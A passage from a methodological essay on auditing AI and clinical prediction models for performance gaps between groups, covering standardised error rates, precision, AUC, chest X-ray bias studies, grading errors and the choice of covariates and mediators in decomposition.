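In the naive analysis, the system is significantly better for men on one set and significantly worse on the other. With speaker effects included, neither difference is significant. Despite the thousands of recordings, the sample for comparing men and women is only 40 people or fewer. In the last column, Liu and colleagues also adjusted for what the speakers read, using 300 numbers that summarise the words of each sentence. Both ratios moved towards 1, which suggests that part of the difference came from the texts, but the intervals are far too wide to be sure.

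Giving every user a fixed effect would remove all stable differences between people, recorded or not. This fails for sex or native language, because each user stays in one group and the fixed effects absorb the whole group difference. It can work for experience, since new users who stay become experienced ones. In the Claude comparison, following the same people from their first week to their seventh month would remove stable differences between early and late adopters, along with the simple kind of survivorship bias in which less successful users leave. The analyst would still have to separate users' learning from improvements in Claude over the same months.

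## Which error measures can be standardised

The error rate is an average over cases. Any other measure that averages a score for each case, such as the mean squared error of a risk estimate, can be reweighted in the same way. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, show how to estimate this error for a population whose covariates are known but whose outcomes are not, so the standard mix can come from cases that nobody has graded.

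Many audits report measures that don't work like this. Take a model that answers yes or no, such as a disease detector. A case is positive if the disease is present and negative if it isn't, and the model either flags the case or doesn't. This gives four counts: true positives (TP, positive and flagged), false positives (FP, negative but flagged), false negatives (FN, positive but missed) and true negatives (TN, negative and not flagged).

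| Measure | Definition | How to standardise |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | (FP + FN) / all cases | Reweight all cases |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Reweight the negative cases |
| False negative rate (1 − sensitivity) | FN / (FN + TP) | Reweight the positive cases |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Reweight the counts, then divide |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Reweight the counts, then divide |
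| Pooled word error rate | All word errors / all words spoken | Reweight errors and words, then divide |
| AUC (or AUROC) | Chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, ties counting half | Reweight pairs of cases |

### False positive and false negative rates

A false positive rate is an average over negative cases only, so the auditor needs each stratum's share of the negative cases. Write $q_s$ for that share in the standard mix. The standardised rate is

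$$\mathrm{FPR}^*_g = \sum_s q_s\,\mathrm{FPR}_{gs}.$$

Analysts can easily use the shares of all cases by mistake. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients, and a disease detector has the same false positive rate for both groups at each age. The only difference is that more older patients are ill in group A than in group B.

| Patients | False positive rate, both groups | A: healthy | A: false positives | B: healthy | B: false positives |
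|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 5% | 900 | 45 | 900 | 45 |
| Older | 20% | 400 | 80 | 800 | 160 |
| All | | 1,300 | 125 (9.6%) | 1,700 | 205 (12.1%) |

The crude gap in false positive rates is 2.4 points. Weights based on all patients would not change it, because the two groups already have the same age mix. Among healthy patients, however, the age mixes differ. Of the pooled healthy patients, 60% are younger and 40% are older. Applying that mix to both groups removes the gap, giving each a false positive rate of 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%.

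False negative rates can be standardised in the same way, using positive cases. If nobody knows the true labels in the standard population, the analyst has to estimate them. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) gives weighting, regression and doubly robust estimators for this situation. The regression estimator replaces each missing label with the estimated probability that the case is positive.

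### Precision, F1 and word error rate

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are really positive. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all cases that are positive. If $\pi$ is the prevalence and specificity is one minus the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\times\text{sensitivity}}{\pi\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})},$$

a formula that *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) uses to carry a marker's precision from one population to another. It is valid only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, which is an assumption. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in every group would give these results:

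| Prevalence | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 0.59 |
| 25% | 73% | 0.76 |
| 40% | 84% | 0.82 |

To compare two groups at a prevalence of 25%, the auditor reweights the cases in each group so that 25% are positive, then computes precision or F1 from the weighted totals. Averaging precision across strata generally gives a different answer, because the strata contribute different numbers of flagged cases.

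Crude precision still matters to the people concerned. In a group with 10% prevalence, more than half of those flagged are healthy, whatever the cause. But precision can rank groups in the opposite order from the false positive rate. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines models that predict "no finding", a label for X-rays without disease, so a false positive is an ill patient classified as healthy. Women and younger patients had a higher false positive rate, but the share of their "no finding" predictions that were wrong (one minus precision) was lower. The paper attributes the reversal to prevalence, since few young patients are ill.

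The same caution applies to the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. For a chest X-ray model, *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports gaps in this measure of 8.7 points between race groups, 4.1 between age groups and 1.6 between the sexes. Disease prevalence in its data varied substantially by race, so part of the 8.7-point gap may be due to differences in case mix.

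Recording length causes a similar problem in speech recognition, because long recordings count for more in a pooled word error rate. Suppose two groups each make 50 commands of 5 words and 50 dictations, and the system gets 20% of words wrong in commands and 5% in dictations for both groups. If group A's dictations are 100 words long and group B's are 20, the pooled rates are 300 / 5,250 = 5.7% and 100 / 1,250 = 8.0%. The rates differ because commands make up 5% of group A's words and 20% of group B's, even though both groups have the same mix of recordings. Standardising by share of words removes the gap. If commands make up 10% of words in the standard mix, both groups have a rate of 6.5%. Averaging the word error rates of individual recordings also gives both groups the same rate, 12.5%, but this is a different measure in which a five-word command counts as much as a long dictation.

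### AUC and a perfectly calibrated score

AUC is popular in medical audits because it needs no threshold. It depends on prevalence for risk scores, although many people believe it doesn't. For a diagnostic test, AUC is independent of prevalence if the distribution of scores stays the same among ill patients and among healthy ones.

A score is perfectly calibrated if exactly 10% of the people given a risk of 0.1 turn out to be positive, and likewise for every other risk. Suppose such a score is used for two groups. In group A, half the people have a risk of 0.1 and half 0.9. In group B, half have 0.4 and half 0.6. The score equals each person's true risk, so no model could do better for either group.

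In group A, 90% of positive people have the high score and 90% of negative people have the low one. A random positive person therefore outscores a random negative one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They tie with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Ties count half, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. In group B, the same steps give 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.24 + 0.24) = 0.60. If the model predicts "positive" for risks above 0.5, it is wrong for 10% of group A and 40% of group B. The groups therefore differ by 30 points in both AUC and error rate, and retraining could not close the gap.

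Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, works out the general relationship for correct risk scores. If risks are spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, with mean $\bar r$,

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac12+\frac{b-a}{12\,\bar r(1-\bar r)}.$$

A wider spread of risks raises the AUC, and so does moving their mean away from one half. Risks between 0 and 0.02 give an AUC of 0.67, while risks between 0.49 and 0.51, an equally narrow range, give 0.51. Stern suggests reading the AUC of a risk model as a measure of how widely risks vary in the population.

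### Standardised and model-based c-statistics

Researchers who test clinical prediction models in new hospitals have faced this problem for years. When the AUC (which they call the c-statistic) is lower in a new hospital, they want to know whether the model is wrong for the patients there or those patients are harder to tell apart.

One approach is to standardise. AUC compares pairs, so each pair's weight is the product of the two cases' weights. With scores $r_i$ and case weights $w_i$,

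$$\mathrm{AUC}^*_g=\frac{\sum_{i\in \text{pos}}\sum_{j\in\text{neg}} w_i w_j\left[\mathbf 1(r_i>r_j)+\tfrac12\mathbf 1(r_i=r_j)\right]}{\sum_{i\in \text{pos}}\sum_{j\in\text{neg}} w_i w_j},$$

where both sums run over group $g$. Averaging the AUCs of separate strata would not do, because it leaves out every pair whose members come from different strata.

Suppose a third group also has risks of 0.1 and 0.9, but 90% of its people are at 0.1. Its error rate is 10%, like group A's, but its AUC is only 0.74, because half of its positive people have the low score. Reweighting it to group A's half-and-half mix, with a weight of 0.56 for people at 0.1 and 5 for people at 0.9, raises the AUC to 0.90. The crude AUC gap was therefore entirely a composition effect.

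*Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (2023) takes its weights from a model that predicts which sample a patient came from, much like the classifier weights in the previous section. For eight thrombosis models tested in 12 datasets, standardisation made the c-statistics more alike, so case mix explained part of the difference. In simulations, the method was unbiased only when the weighting model allowed for curved relationships and the samples overlapped.

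Such adjustments can be large. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) compares AUCs on a standard test set with those on reweighted and matched versions. All 12 findings had lower AUCs after either adjustment. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the AUC was 0.92 on the standard set, 0.89 on the reweighted set and 0.85 on the matched set. For an enlarged heart, the figures were 0.81, 0.75 and 0.67.

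Standardisation can't help with groups A and B in the calibrated example, though. No one in group A has a risk of 0.4 or 0.6, so there is no overlap. The model-based c-statistic avoids this by asking what AUC the model should achieve in each group if its risk estimates were right. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, describe the procedure:

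1. Compute the model's predicted risk for every patient in the new sample.
2. Draw an artificial outcome for each patient from that risk, so that a patient with a risk of 0.4 is positive 40% of the time.
3. Compute the c-statistic with the artificial outcomes.
4. Repeat at least 100 times and average.

For the calibrated example, this gives 0.90 for group A and 0.60 for group B. These values match what the auditor observed, so the gap is not evidence that the scores are wrong for group B.

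Nieboer and colleagues tested the idea in simulations. When the new patients were more alike than the original ones but the predictors had the same effects, the c-statistic (AUC) fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The model-based value was also about 0.88, so case mix explained the fall. When the new patients varied more but the predictors had weaker effects, the c-statistic stayed at 0.92. The model-based value was 0.96, so the weaker effects had cancelled out the gain from the more varied case mix. Equal AUCs in two groups therefore do not prove that the groups are treated equally.

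A model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury had a c-statistic of 0.71 in the trial used to build it, and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other datasets. Two of those datasets had almost the same c-statistic for different reasons. In one, it was 0.68 against a model-based 0.69, so the drop from 0.71 mostly reflected case mix. In the other, it was 0.69 against a model-based 0.77, which suggests that the predictors worked differently for those patients.

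The model-based c-statistic has a serious limitation in a fairness audit. It takes the model's own risks as the benchmark, so it can show whether the scores are right on average, but not whether the developer collected equally useful information about both groups. Suppose people in group B have true risks of 0.1 and 0.9, like those in group A, but the model lacks the feature that separates them in group B. It gives a score of 0.6 to a set of people of whom 62.5% have a risk of 0.9, and a score of 0.4 to a set of whom 37.5% do. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and the observed and model-based AUCs are both 0.60, although a better model could reach 0.90.

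### Chest X-rays resampled by age and disease

The best-known application of these ideas to AI began with the "no finding" study, in which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on three large chest X-ray datasets, separately and combined. In the dataset that recorded race and insurance, the models more often classified ill patients as healthy if they were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. The models also classified healthy patients in these groups as ill less often. The team took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since noise alone should increase both kinds of error.

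Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that a single threshold applied to groups with different ages and disease rates would produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, one of the datasets, "no finding" applied to 7–9% of women over 40, depending on race, but 14–21% of women under 40. They argued that resampling can correct such differences but not systematic mislabelling.

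Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested the argument in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They used 127,118 X-rays from CheXpert and 183,207 from MIMIC-CXR, and trained a neural network on part of each dataset to detect 14 conditions. They set one decision threshold per model and condition, so that the false positive rate across all patients was 20%. More than three-quarters of the X-rays in each dataset came from White patients. Black patients were younger on average, and fewer of their X-rays showed pleural effusion (33% against 41% in CheXpert, and 16% against 27% in MIMIC-CXR).

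The team then resampled the test sets with replacement so that the race groups had equal numbers and similar ages and disease rates. This is direct standardisation by sampling, in which a case that would otherwise get a weight of three is included about three times. The table gives error rates before and after resampling, and each gap is the rate for Black patients minus the rate for white patients.

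| Finding and test set | Kind of error | Original: white / Black | Gap | Resampled: white / Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | False positives | 20% / 23% | 3 points | 20% / 20% | 0 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | False positives | 19% / 25% | 6 points | 20% / 21% | 1 point |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | False negatives | 23% / 29% | 6 points | 22% / 28% | 6 points |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | False negatives | 16% / 21% | 5 points | 15% / 20% | 5 points |

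For "no finding", most of the gap was a composition effect. Age is one likely reason, and the mix of diseases may be another. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the ill patients their models missed had relatively few effusions, so a group with fewer effusions should have more misses overall. Balancing the share of effusions would remove that difference.

Resampling did not shrink the gap in missed pleural effusions. The CheXpert model's sensitivity was still 0.72 for Black patients and 0.78 for white patients. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at detecting effusions in Black patients, but the resampled AUC was lower for Black patients only in CheXpert (0.85 against 0.87). In MIMIC-CXR it was slightly higher (0.90 against 0.89), and Black patients also had fewer false positives. The MIMIC-CXR model separated X-rays with and without effusion at least as well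 for Black patients, but gave their X-rays lower scores, so fewer crossed the common threshold.

Resampling narrowed the confidence interval for CheXpert's sensitivity in Black patients from 68–74% to 71–73%. But it did so by copying X-rays, which adds no information, so the wider interval is the better guide. The gap for effusions is large enough to remain even with the wider interval.

Glocker and colleagues also trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. The false positive rate for "no finding" in Black patients was 23% on the CheXpert test set and 25% on the MIMIC-CXR test set, whichever dataset the model was trained on. If the gaps came from biases peculiar to one training dataset, a model trained on the other should have shown different gaps, so the result suggests that they come from the test patients. It is weaker evidence against biases common to both datasets, such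 as a white majority or labels produced by similar software.

Later work has not settled how much the models themselves contribute to the gaps between groups, beyond case mix. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained thousands of models and measured how well each one's internal features could predict a patient's age, race and sex. Models whose features predicted these attributes better had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and "no finding" and 0.71 for race and effusions. The gaps were not adjusted for case mix, but the models being compared were tested on the same patients, so case mix alone can't explain why some had larger gaps than others. Glocker and colleagues had cautioned that a model's features can predict race without the model using race to detect disease. Features from a network trained only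 on everyday photographs predicted race about as well as those from a disease-detection model.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) stratifies further, comparing groups within one hospital, X-ray view and age band, and finds that the differences arise at the shared decision threshold. This is consistent with the MIMIC-CXR result for effusions. It also shows why AUC within each group is not enough. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AUC for Black patients compares them only with each other. If a model lowered every score in one group by the same amount, the AUC within that group would not change, but fewer of its members would get treatment. The paper proposes a group-level AUC that also includes pairs with one member from outside the group.

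Researchers now use resampled test sets for newer models too. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) balances groups and disease prevalence so that differences in AUC "can be attributed to model behaviour". That claim is too strong, because balancing removes only differences in the variables the analyst balanced. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* still makes a crude comparison. It reports a difference of around 20 points in "no finding" false positive rates between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, who are unlikely to have similar diseases.

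### Errors that are scored wrongly

All these methods reweight recorded errors. If the reference label, transcript or grader is less reliable for one group, that unreliability affects the group's stratum error rates, and no choice of weights can remove it.

In the running example, suppose the chatbot treats both groups alike, failing on 5% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones. It would then fail on 20 of group B's 400 easy requests and 180 of its 600 hard ones. Suppose also that the grader makes no mistakes on group A's requests but, perhaps because group B's users write in a second language, marks as wrong 4 good answers to B's easy requests and 30 to its hard ones. Group B's recorded error rates would be 24 / 400 = 6% and 210 / 600 = 35%, as in the example. The whole standardised gap of 2.6 points would come from 34 grading mistakes in group B's 1,000 requests.

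An auditor can check for this by having more reliable graders regrade a random sample from each group and stratum, including answers that passed. The sample has to be fairly large, since 100 of group B's requests would contain only three or four of these mistakes. Oversampling the recorded failures helps, because 34 of the 234 would be recorded in error. The same check would be useful where a model grades its own conversations, as in Anthropic's comparison of newer and experienced Claude users. In speech recognition, the equivalent risk is that a transcriber who knows one group's dialect less well may write down the wrong word, so that the system's correct output is counted as an error.

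Label errors can also hide a real gap. Bernhardt and colleagues describe a case where doctors have missed disease more often in one group. If a model has learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes, its predictions match the labels and show no disparity. A model that correctly detects the missed disease appears to make more errors in that group. They argue that relabelling the images may be the only real remedy.

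The accuracy of the chest X-ray labels may differ between patient groups. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and in a check against radiologists its F1 for "no finding" was as low as 0.76. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues noted that nobody had examined its accuracy in different patient groups. Unequal care can also make labels less accurate for some groups, because a record has no result for a test that no one ordered. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* found that Black emergency patients at two hospitals were less likely than white patients to get many laboratory tests. Matching patients on clinical characteristics narrowed or reversed the differences, but many remained significant.

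*From Detection to Mitigation* reports that disagreements over chest X-ray labels were generally low and similar across groups, with the largest differences by age, and concludes that label noise is unlikely to be a major cause of the gaps it found. But low disagreement shows only that readers are consistent, and readers who all tend to miss the same disease in the same patients will agree on the wrong label.

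*False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) measured how much the choice of labels can change an audit. It studied models that outline the vertebrae and discs of the neck in MRI scans, using a public collection of 1,255 scans. Experts had checked the outlines in about 40% of the scans, and a model trained on those outlines had produced the rest. The measure was the Dice score, which is F1 computed over the points of a single scan. Because each scan has its own score, an auditor can reweight the average directly. However, Dice tends to give larger structures higher scores, and men's vertebrae and discs are 23–24% larger than women's.

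The team scored one model's outlines of 76 scans twice, once against the experts' outlines and once against those of a second model trained only on expert labels.

| | Expert labels | Automated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Significant group differences (of 63 tests) | 0 | 11 |
| Spread between best and worst age group | 2.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Standard deviation within groups | 0.058 | 0.014 |

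All 11 significant results concerned age. The automated labels made the age gap smaller, but they also cut the variation within groups to about a quarter. Juni and colleagues conclude that this drop in variation made a trivial difference statistically significant. They trace the drop to the two models' shared training data, which leads the models to make similar mistakes, so comparing them measures their agreement more than their accuracy. A chatbot audit could have the same problem if the grader and chatbot come from the same model family.

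An earlier study of breast MRI found the opposite distortion. Its automated labels were biased against one group and exaggerated a real gap, lowering the ratio of the two groups' success rates from 0.87 with expert labels to 0.82. The neck study included only about 20 Black patients among its 76 scans, so its result on expert labels is weak evidence that the model is fair by race. Its comparison between the two sets of labels is more reliable, because the patients, images and model's outlines were the same for both.

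## Choosing which covariates to hold fixed

A standardised gap depends on which covariates the auditor holds fixed. In the running example, the gap is 13.4 points with nothing held fixed and 2.6 points with the share of hard requests held fixed. Holding another covariate fixed could widen or narrow it. The calculation works with any list of covariates, so the auditor has to choose the list based on a view of how the errors arise and, sometimes, of what the developer should be responsible for.

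### Inputs, true labels and scores

Pfohl and colleagues compare three things that an audit can hold fixed: the inputs (the recorded features that go into the model), the true labels (such as ill or healthy) and the model's scores (its estimated risks). The task covariates of the earlier sections are inputs or summaries of them. Which choice closes the gap depends on why the groups differ. There are three simple cases:

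- **Covariate shift:** the groups have different inputs, but the same inputs lead to the same outcomes. Parcels for rural customers travel further than parcels for city customers and so arrive late more often, but at any given distance both are equally likely to be late.
- **Label shift:** the outcome is more common in one group but looks the same wherever it occurs. Children at a clinic have flu more often than adults, but flu causes a fever equally often in both.
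- **Outcome shift:** the groups have the same inputs, but these lead to different outcomes. Pupils at two schools study equally long hours, but one school sets a harder exam, so fewer of its pupils pass.

In a fourth case, presentation shift, the outcome is equally common in both groups but looks different in each, as when a disease causes different symptoms in men and women. Real data often contain several of these cases at once.

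The table shows which covariates an auditor can hold fixed to close the gap in error rates between groups. The "best possible" model is one that no other model with the same information could outperform.

| Why the groups differ | Model without the group label | Best possible model with the group label |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs, for any model; also scores, for the best possible one | Inputs or scores |
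| Label shift | True labels, for any model | Scores |
| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a mixture | None of the three | Scores |

The flu example shows why the group label matters. Let adults be group A and children group B, in equal numbers, and suppose that 10% of the adults and 50% of the children have flu. At any age, 80% of people with flu and 10% of people without it have a fever. If a model's only input is fever, its most accurate rule is to predict flu for everyone with a fever. This rule is wrong for 11% of adults and 15% of children, a crude gap of 4 points. In both groups, it misses 20% of flu cases and wrongly flags 10% of people without flu, so the gap disappears once both groups have the same share of flu cases. Holding fever fixed does not equalise the error rates, because among people with a fever the prediction is wrong for 53% of adults and 11% of children.

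If the model also receives each patient's age group, its best prediction for every adult is "no flu", because flu is rarer among adults and even an adult with a fever has only a 47% chance of having it. This lowers the adult error rate from 11% to 10%. But the model now misses all adult flu cases, compared with 20% of children's, and flags no healthy adults, compared with 10% of healthy children. If 30% of each group had flu, as in the pooled data, the error rate would be 30% for adults and 13% for children. Holding the true labels fixed therefore produces a gap of −17 points, even though the model does as well as it can for each group.

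Holding the score fixed closes the gap for such a model because its estimated risks are accurate for each group. Two people with the same score therefore have the same chance of an error, as in the earlier calibrated-score example. If a model receives the group label but is not the best possible, none of the three choices is sure to close the gap.

### Comparing one group with everyone

Pfohl and colleagues test these predictions with a statistic that compares a group with the whole population instead of with another group. Let $v_i$ be the value, for case $i$, of whatever the audit holds fixed, and let $p_g(v)$ be the probability that a case with value $v$ came from group $g$. With $y_i$ equal to 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the statistic is

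$$T_g = R_g - \frac{\sum_i p_g(v_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i p_g(v_i)},$$

where both sums run over all cases from all groups. The second term is the population's error rate reweighted to group $g$'s mix. If errors do not depend on the group once $v$ is fixed, $T_g$ should be zero apart from sampling noise.

In the running example, with difficulty held fixed, the weights for group B are 1/3 for an easy request and 3/4 for a hard one. The reweighted population error rate is 22.4%, so $T_B$ = 23.4 − 22.4 = 1.0 points, and $T_A$ is −1.0. Their difference of 2.0 points equals the unexplained part under Neumark's reference, because both methods compare each group with the combined error rate in each stratum.

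$T_B$ is well below the 3.4-point gap at group B's mix because the population includes B's own requests. If group B had sent 9,000 requests in the same proportions, $T_B$ would fall to 0.2 points. So a small value for a large group is weak evidence of equal treatment.

The weights never exceed 1, so a few rare cases cannot dominate the estimate. But the statistic fails without warning when the inputs nearly reveal the group. The weights are then close to 1 for the group's cases and close to 0 for all others, so the group is compared with itself and $T_g$ is near zero. Pfohl and colleagues call this subgroup separability, and find that the inputs then appear to explain the differences whatever the true structure. The full text of a chatbot prompt could easily reveal the group this way through its spelling, names and dialect.

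### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues simulated each structure with one input, two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. They trained boosted decision trees on 50,000 cases, with and without the group label, and tested them on another 20,000. For models without the group label, holding the inputs fixed removed the difference in performance only under covariate shift or when the inputs revealed the group. Holding the true labels fixed generally worked only under label shift, and stopped working when the model received the group label. Holding the scores fixed worked whenever the scores were accurate for each group. Reweighting to Cai and colleagues' shared distribution gave similar results.

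These results confirm the theory under favourable conditions. With one input and 50,000 training cases, the models were probably close to the best possible, so the simulations provide little evidence about poor models.

The team then analysed census records from California, for which the true structure is unknown. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000, using data on about 950,000 people. The other was to predict whether a person aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance, using data on about 729,000 people. The inputs for both tasks included age, education and marital status. The income inputs also included occupation and working hours, and the insurance inputs included disability and citizenship. The team compared six racial and ethnic groups. The share earning over $50,000 ranged from 20% of Hispanic people to 50% of white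 people, and the share with public insurance ranged from 29% of Asian people to 51% of Black people.

Differences in inputs explained more of the performance gaps between groups in the income task than in the insurance task, where they generally did not explain the gaps. Adding the group label improved insurance predictions for nearly every group but helped less with income. Covariate shift therefore describes the income task better, though not exactly. In the insurance task, people with the same recorded features had different chances of being insured depending on their group. An unrecorded covariate could be the reason, or the recorded features may be related to insurance coverage differently in different groups.

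White and Hispanic people made up about three-quarters of the records in both tasks, so their statistics would be fairly small in any case. The smallest group, which combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, had only 8,910 people in the income data. Risk estimates for this group were inaccurate even when the model received the group label, but less so when each group had its own model. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the joint model may have fitted this group poorly because the group was so small.

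### A poor model can show no standardised gap

The main caveat to this approach is that it can hide poor fit. Under covariate shift, a model that does not receive the group label will show no gap at fixed inputs, however bad it is, because cases with the same inputs get the same prediction and have the same outcome probabilities in every group. As Pfohl and colleagues point out, holding the inputs fixed therefore cannot separate errors that no model could avoid from errors due to poor fit, such as those caused by having too few training cases from one group. Holding the scores fixed has a similar weakness, since a poorly fitted model with severe fairness problems can still have scores that mean the same thing in every group.

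A variant of the running example shows how much this can hide. Suppose the chatbot fails on 5% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones, whichever group sends them. The overall error rates are 10% for group A and 20% for group B, and the standardised gap is zero at any mix. Suppose also that a better-trained chatbot would fail on only 10% of the hard requests. The error rates would then be 6% and 8%:

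| Chatbot | Errors on hard requests | A: error rate | B: error rate | Crude gap | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 0 |
| Better trained | 10% | 6% | 8% | 2 points | 0 |

Eight of the ten points come from the chatbot's avoidable weakness on hard requests, but a Kitagawa decomposition counts all ten as a composition effect. The requests may be hard only because the training data contained few like them. A chatbot trained mostly on American legal texts will do badly on questions about Kenyan law, and most people who ask those questions will be Kenyan. Standardising by topic would count these failures as a composition effect, although the developer could have collected more Kenyan legal texts.

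*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. A chest X-ray model performed worst on patients under 40 in all three datasets with age records. Its F1 for them was 0.34 where they made up 6% of patients, 0.44 where they made up 19% and 0.62 where they made up 32%. The paper attributes the poor results to this group's small share of the data. This explanation is plausible, but F1 also falls when disease is rare, as it tends to be among the young, and three datasets can differ in many other ways.

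A composition effect may therefore still reflect a fault in the model. It may also arise because some requests are hard for any system, and the only way to close that part of the gap might be to serve group A worse. To tell these causes apart, an auditor needs an outside benchmark for each stratum, such as the error rate of the best available model or of a skilled person. In the example, the chatbot's error rate exceeds that of the better-trained one by 4 points for group A and 12 for group B.

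The crude gap also reflects what users experience. Group B's users have 100 more failures per 1,000 requests than group A's, which matters to them even though anyone else with the same requests would have fared as badly.

### Mediators

Some covariates describe what the user wants done, while others describe how the user's group affects the way the request reaches the model. Group membership may lead to errors through dialect, the wording of a prompt, microphone quality or the stage of a disease at a patient's first scan. A covariate that transmits the group's effect in this way is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes part of the effect the auditor is trying to measure.

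The table splits the requests in the running example by whether the user wrote in a regional dialect. The totals are the same as before.

| Requests | A: number | A: errors | B: number | B: errors | Error rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, standard wording | 600 | 24 | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Easy, dialect | 200 | 16 | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Hard, standard wording | 160 | 40 | 360 | 90 | 25% |
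| Hard, dialect | 40 | 20 | 240 | 120 | 50% |

The gap is 2.6 points with difficulty held fixed and zero with difficulty and dialect both held fixed. An auditor could use the second figure to report that the chatbot treats the two groups alike, even though it fails twice as often on requests in dialect, and group B writes in dialect twice as often as group A at each level of difficulty. The first figure is the better measure of whether people in group B get equally good results when they want the same thing done, because the second measures only whether anything besides difficulty and dialect separates the groups.

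Many covariates play both roles. A long prompt may mean a complicated task or a wordy writer, and background noise may come from where someone chose to record or from a cheap phone. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) give the medical example of ultrasound patients whose local referral policies send them for scans at different stages of disease. Holding the stage fixed would show whether the model reads similar scans equally well in each place. It would also hide the loss of accuracy caused by late referral, which a health service might want to know about even if the developer can do nothing about it.

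Jones and colleagues pair this case with another in which breast cancer looks different in men and women because of natural differences in breast density. They consider the difference in the breast cancer case legitimate and the one in the first case unfair, yet the two cases have the same causal structure, and no one can tell them apart from data alone. As a rough guide, they suggest imagining the model in a setting free of bias and asking whether the difference would still be there. Answering that takes clinical knowledge and ethical judgement.

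Epidemiologists have long had a similar dispute about race and socioeconomic position. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* describes an argument by Kaufman and Cooper that a person's race is fixed before their measured social and physical status, so adjusting for that status controls for too much. The paper adds that the answer may depend on timing, since family circumstances at birth may confound a comparison, while adult income is more likely to be a mediator. Timing is also a useful check in AI audits, because a user's tenth request of the day may be a reaction to the previous nine answers, while the first can reflect only what the user brought to the chatbot.

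### Decompositions as hypothetical changes

One way to choose covariates is to decide what change the adjustment should represent. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, suggest that when a regression adjusts for early socioeconomic status, the race coefficient can, in some contexts, be read as the inequality that would remain if that status were the same across groups. This interpretation doesn't require imagining a change in anyone's race.

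*Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017) extends the idea. It compares the hourly wages of Black and white men in their early forties, using a US survey that had followed people since 1979. The gap in log wages was −0.41, meaning that Black men earned about a third less. The paper then estimates how the gap would change if Black men had the same distribution of childhood family circumstances, or of scores on a test taken as young people, as white men.

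| Hypothetical change | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalise childhood circumstances | −0.41 | −0.30 | 26% |
| Equalise test scores among men with the same childhood circumstances | −0.30 | −0.11 | 65% |
| Equalise both | −0.41 | −0.11 | 74% |
| Equalise test scores only | −0.41 | −0.14 | 66% |

The second row's result is almost as good as the fourth's, but it starts from a smaller gap because it excludes the part due to childhood circumstances. The fourth row changes only test scores and leaves childhood circumstances as they are, which is closer to what a school reform might do. Its final gap combines the −0.11 that remains with everything equalised and the share of the childhood effect that does not run through test scores. The estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so the 66% is far from exact. Equalising years of education instead of test scores would reduce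 the gap by only 27%.

Equalising a distribution is a hypothetical operation on groups, not a plan for individuals. *Choosing an Optimal Method for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2021) describes it as random draws. To estimate how much of a health gap between Black women and white men comes from childhood abuse, the analyst assigns each Black woman an abuse level drawn from the distribution among white men.

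The same reading turns the running example into a set of possible changes:

| Hypothetical change | A: error rate | B: error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 23.4% | 13.4 points |
| B's requests have A's mix of difficulty | 10% | 11.8% | 1.8 points |
| B writes in dialect as seldom as A, at each difficulty | 10% | 20% | 10.0 points |
| The chatbot handles dialect as well as standard wording | 8.2% | 16.6% | 8.4 points |

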